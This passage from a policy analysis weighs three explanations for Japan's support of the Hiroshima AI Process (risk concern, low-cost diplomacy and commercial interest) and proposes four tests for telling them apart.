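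Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University is more doubtful that concern about AI risk motivated Japan's support. In CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, written in June 2025 with Japanese government funding, Ichikawa separates the ordinary social risks of new technology from the fear that future AI could threaten humanity's survival. Ichikawa says this fear is much weaker in Japan than in the West, so hardly anyone in Japan was discussing strict rules in advance. Ichikawa also notes that the chapters on risk in Japan's AI strategies begin with the country's "international contribution", and concludes that the strategy was more about interoperability than about reducing risks at home.

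That description predates the AI agent incidents of 2026 and the government's new attention to frontier models. Officials may also have been more worried than the public. *Systemic Strategy* (Jiang Tianjiao and Zhang Shuyan, 2026) records that Japan's draft principles for AI research already included keeping AI systems controllable in 2017. In its 2018 draft principles on the use of AI, the government merged that principle into a broader one about proper use.

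### Inexpensive diplomacy

Jiang and Zhang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, give the fullest account of the HAIP as diplomacy. They ask how a country in the second tier of AI powers, behind the United States and China, can influence international rules. They argue that Japan does this by working through institutions, supplying them with draft texts and presenting its own practices as a model.

In 2016, for example, Japan invited an OECD director to observe a G7 ministers' meeting it hosted. Japanese experts then shared the draft principles from that meeting at an OECD conference, and the OECD agreed to build on them. In 2019 Japan hosted the G20, a larger group that includes China and India, and put AI on its agenda for the first time. The G20 adopted the same principles as the OECD. Japan followed the same pattern with the HAIP.

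Their research comes from a state-funded project on Chinese strategy, and China competes with Japan for influence over AI rules. But Ichikawa, who had Japanese funding, reaches a similar view. Japan cannot set standards through market power, as the United States could, or lead global standardisation like the EU, so it tries to make other countries' systems fit together. As the only Asian member of the G7, it can also ease worries that the rules are too Western. In *Japan's Hiroshima AI Process*, Ema, Kudo and colleagues (2026) call the result a "third way" between EU law and the American market-led approach, and say other democracies without great power could adopt it. Iida is a co-author, so this is partly an official's assessment of his own work.

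Japan may also have chosen the HAIP because it required little of Japan, although this argument does not appear in any of these sources. The process is named after a Japanese city, so Japan gets some credit whenever a country endorses it or a company reports. Because it binds no one, Japan can earn this credit without passing a law, disciplining a company or asking a partner to give anything up. Habuka's research found that the HAIP's principles were well aligned with countries' existing policies. The principles were therefore easy to accept, but accepting them changed little.

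Japan can gain credit for the number of reports regardless of what they contain. Tokyo College's *AI ガバナンスと透明性レポートの実践に向けて* (2026), an account of a November 2025 event in Tokyo that the Cabinet Office and MIC backed, says that Japan has the most reporting companies. On that basis, the organisers thought it no exaggeration to say that Japan led the world in disclosure on AI governance. An article from the World Economic Forum (2025), a member of the Partners' Community, expressed hope that the process could become the backbone of global AI governance.

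Concern for its reputation may have influenced Japan's brief interest in binding rules. In February 2024 a team from the governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to meet notification and reporting duties. Ichikawa writes that the party wanted to protect Japan from criticism for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world, and not necessarily to reduce risks in Japan. This is Ichikawa's interpretation, and Ichikawa quotes no one who drafted the bill.

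Jiang and Zhang are less convincing about how much influence Japan gained. They write that France, Germany and South Korea followed Japan's light approach to privacy, and they illustrate that approach with Japanese guidelines from April 2024 and the AI Promotion Act of 2025. But the sources they cite for the other countries' measures are earlier, from 2022 and 2023. Japan may well have wanted standing but gained less than they believe.

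### Commercial interest

Japanese companies buy, adapt and sell AI in many countries, so strict rules that differ from place to place would cost them money. A voluntary international code gives them something to show foreign customers, and lets Japan argue that a respected standard already exists and new laws can wait. Officials and business groups have expressed much of this reasoning, though nobody appears to have published it as a full explanation of the HAIP.

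In July 2023, while the G7 was still working on the code, an unnamed official told reporters that Japan was leaning towards softer rules than the EU's. According to The Japan Times (2023), the government wanted AI to boost growth and help make Japan a leader in advanced chips. The newspaper added that a softer Japanese approach could weaken the EU's attempt to make its rules, including the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, a global benchmark. Matsuo, the AI council's chair, called the EU's rules "a little too strict", according to CoinGeek.

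Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation, had similar worries two years earlier. Its response to the EU's draft AI law, *欧州AI規制法案に対する意見* (2021), supported the aim of trustworthy AI but warned that vague definitions could discourage investment in Europe and hold back young AI companies. Keidanren wanted any new rules kept to the necessary minimum. Its *AI活用戦略 Ⅱ* (2023), published two weeks before the Code of Conduct, called for Japan to develop trustworthy AI strategically, in step with rulemaking.

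The University of Tokyo promoted the reporting framework to companies in a similar way. Its flyer (Tokyo College, 2025) told them that reporting would make them more credible to buyers and investors, and that it involved "no legal obligation or audit requirement".

Light rules may also have attracted foreign investment. Taira credited Japan's approach with attracting six to seven trillion yen for data centres. Jiang and Zhang point to OpenAI's Tokyo office and to investments of $2.9 billion by Microsoft and more than $8 billion by Oracle, which the companies announced in April 2024. But the companies had other reasons to expand in Japan, such as the size of its market. They also made these announcements while the governing party was calling for regulation. According to Japan Up Close (2024), the party asked for rules on generative AI in February and extended the proposal in April to models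 that pose extreme risks. Investors may have expected any rules to be mild, but they could not have been sure that Japan would leave AI unregulated.

The bigger difficulty is that reporting under the HAIP exempts nobody from EU law, so a Japanese company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe still has to follow the AI Act. The commercial benefit would have to come from fewer new laws in Japan and elsewhere, and from reusing some of the same paperwork.

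### The choice between voluntary and binding rules

Japan preferred voluntary rules before the HAIP existed. According to Japan Up Close, METI wrote in 2021 that binding AI rules across all sectors were "unnecessary at the moment".

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US non-profit organisation, belongs to the HAIP Partners' Community and has called the process "critical progress". But in June 2025 it told the G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not give people the legal clarity needed to protect their rights. It urged them to turn the HAIP's principles into enforceable law, ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, and require the termination of any AI system that escapes human control. Daisuke Akimoto made a related point in The Diplomat in 2024, arguing that Japan should first write its own AI rules if it wants to lead on global ones.

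An obvious defence of a voluntary framework is that a binding text would have lost the support of some G7 members or the companies. This argument is plausible, though it is hard to find a full published version. According to CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, the G7's statements from spring 2023 did not try to harmonise members' policies. In *HAIP報告枠組みの全体概要と参加企業へのインタビュー結果報告*, Ema (2025) told an audience that included officials that reporting companies wanted the framework to stay voluntary. Meta and several other developers have not reported even though it is voluntary. If Japan had insisted on inspections in October 2023, the G7 would probably have issued no code that year.

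But this reply only explains why the G7's text was voluntary. CAIDP was asking governments to pass domestic laws, which would bind companies whether or not they filled in a questionnaire. Japan could have kept the code voluntary for the Friends Group and made parts of it compulsory for frontier developers that sell in Japan. The Council of Europe's treaty was another possible route. *International Collaboration in AI Governance* (Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2023) was already discussing how Japan should respond to that treaty in the month the G7 issued the code.

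Japan's choice therefore also needs a defence of voluntary rules at home, which Habuka provides. He gives three reasons why, between early 2024 and February 2025, the government moved away from regulating the most powerful models. First, experts still found it hard to judge how safe such models were. Second, the United States had turned against regulation, and the EU was worrying that it had too much. Third, the governing party had lost its majority in October 2024, which made major laws harder to pass. He adds that Japanese companies follow rules so carefully that a new law might frighten them away from AI.

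That carefulness is also an argument for guidance, since companies that follow rules so closely may follow advice as well. Ichikawa thinks that soft law may work in Japan because most businesses there accept it, but warns that it often fails to reach small firms and that malicious actors will ignore it. Soft law is also weaker against frontier risk because the habit of following a ministry's advice belongs to Japanese business and most frontier developers are American, so guidance that works on NTT may have much less effect on OpenAI. Binding rules also have gaps, as the incidents of 2026 showed in Europe and California, but they apply even to companies that would rather not cooperate.

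### How all three explanations can be true

In *AI Diplomacy*, Japan's foreign ministry gives all three motives in one sentence, which describes cooperation with like-minded and developing countries to deal with AI's risks while "promoting the global expansion of Japan's AI business". Taira also combined them in his speech, which covered loss of control, Japan's place in the world and the money for data centres.

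The motives can reinforce each other, because Japanese officials expect safer AI to spread faster. Ministries can also back the process for different reasons. MIC negotiates on AI at the G7 and the OECD, METI promotes industry, and the foreign ministry manages relations with other countries. The HAIP may have survived partly because none of these ministries had much reason to oppose it.

Evidence for one motive does not disprove the others. Japan can gain standing from the HAIP and still be worried about biological weapons. The motives can be distinguished only when they would lead to different decisions. For example, a Japanese developer might find, a month before Japan hosts an AI summit, that its new model gives real help to someone making a pathogen. A government concerned mainly with risk would press the company to delay the release and would warn Japan's partners. One concerned mainly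 with standing would be tempted to keep the matter quiet until after the summit. One concerned mainly with business would look for the mildest safeguard that let the release go ahead.

### Four tests

Such a clear case is rare, but four kinds of evidence can partly substitute for one. The table shows what one would expect to find if each motive were the main one.

| Test | Concern about risk | Inexpensive diplomacy | Commercial interest |
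|---|---|---|---|
| Costs Japan accepted | Money, staff or goodwill spent on making frontier models safer | Meetings, travel and publicity | Spending that helps Japanese companies sell or use AI |
| Attention to severe risks | Weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control raised even when partners prefer other subjects | Whatever subjects partners favour | Mostly risks that put off customers |
| Persistence when allies lost interest | Continued work on testing and safeguards | Continued work while it brings recognition | Continued work on compatible rules, with less on costly duties |
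| Pressure on its own companies | Demands that companies would rather avoid | Encouragement to take part | Protection from demanding rules |

What Japan spent money on matters more than how much it spent. A large budget for Japanese AI models would fit the commercial explanation, and a large conference would fit the diplomatic one. The most informative evidence would be a sacrifice that neither a diplomat nor a business lobby would choose, such as turning away an investment or annoying an ally over a safety requirement.

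General references to "risk" or "safety" are weak evidence of attention to severe risks, because the Code of Conduct also covers bias, copyright and disinformation. A minister who raises loss of control before anyone else does gives better evidence of concern than one who mentions it at a meeting on that subject. Mentions of cyberattacks are harder to interpret than mentions of other severe risks, because any government wants to protect its own networks.

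A government that wanted only recognition might also continue the work after powerful allies lost interest, because a smaller country can then lead more easily. It therefore matters which parts of the work continued. Annual meetings and new members would be consistent with all three explanations, while continued investment in testing dangerous capabilities would mainly support the first.

Japanese ministries can influence companies without a law, so a lack of penalties does not show why Japan supports the framework. Persuading companies to file reports is also weak evidence, because it would serve any of the three motives. Stronger evidence would be that officials asked a developer for something it did not want to give, such as its test results or access for outside testers, and kept asking after it refused. The request would also have to fit what the company builds, since testing whether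 a small customer-service model can help with weapons would achieve very little.
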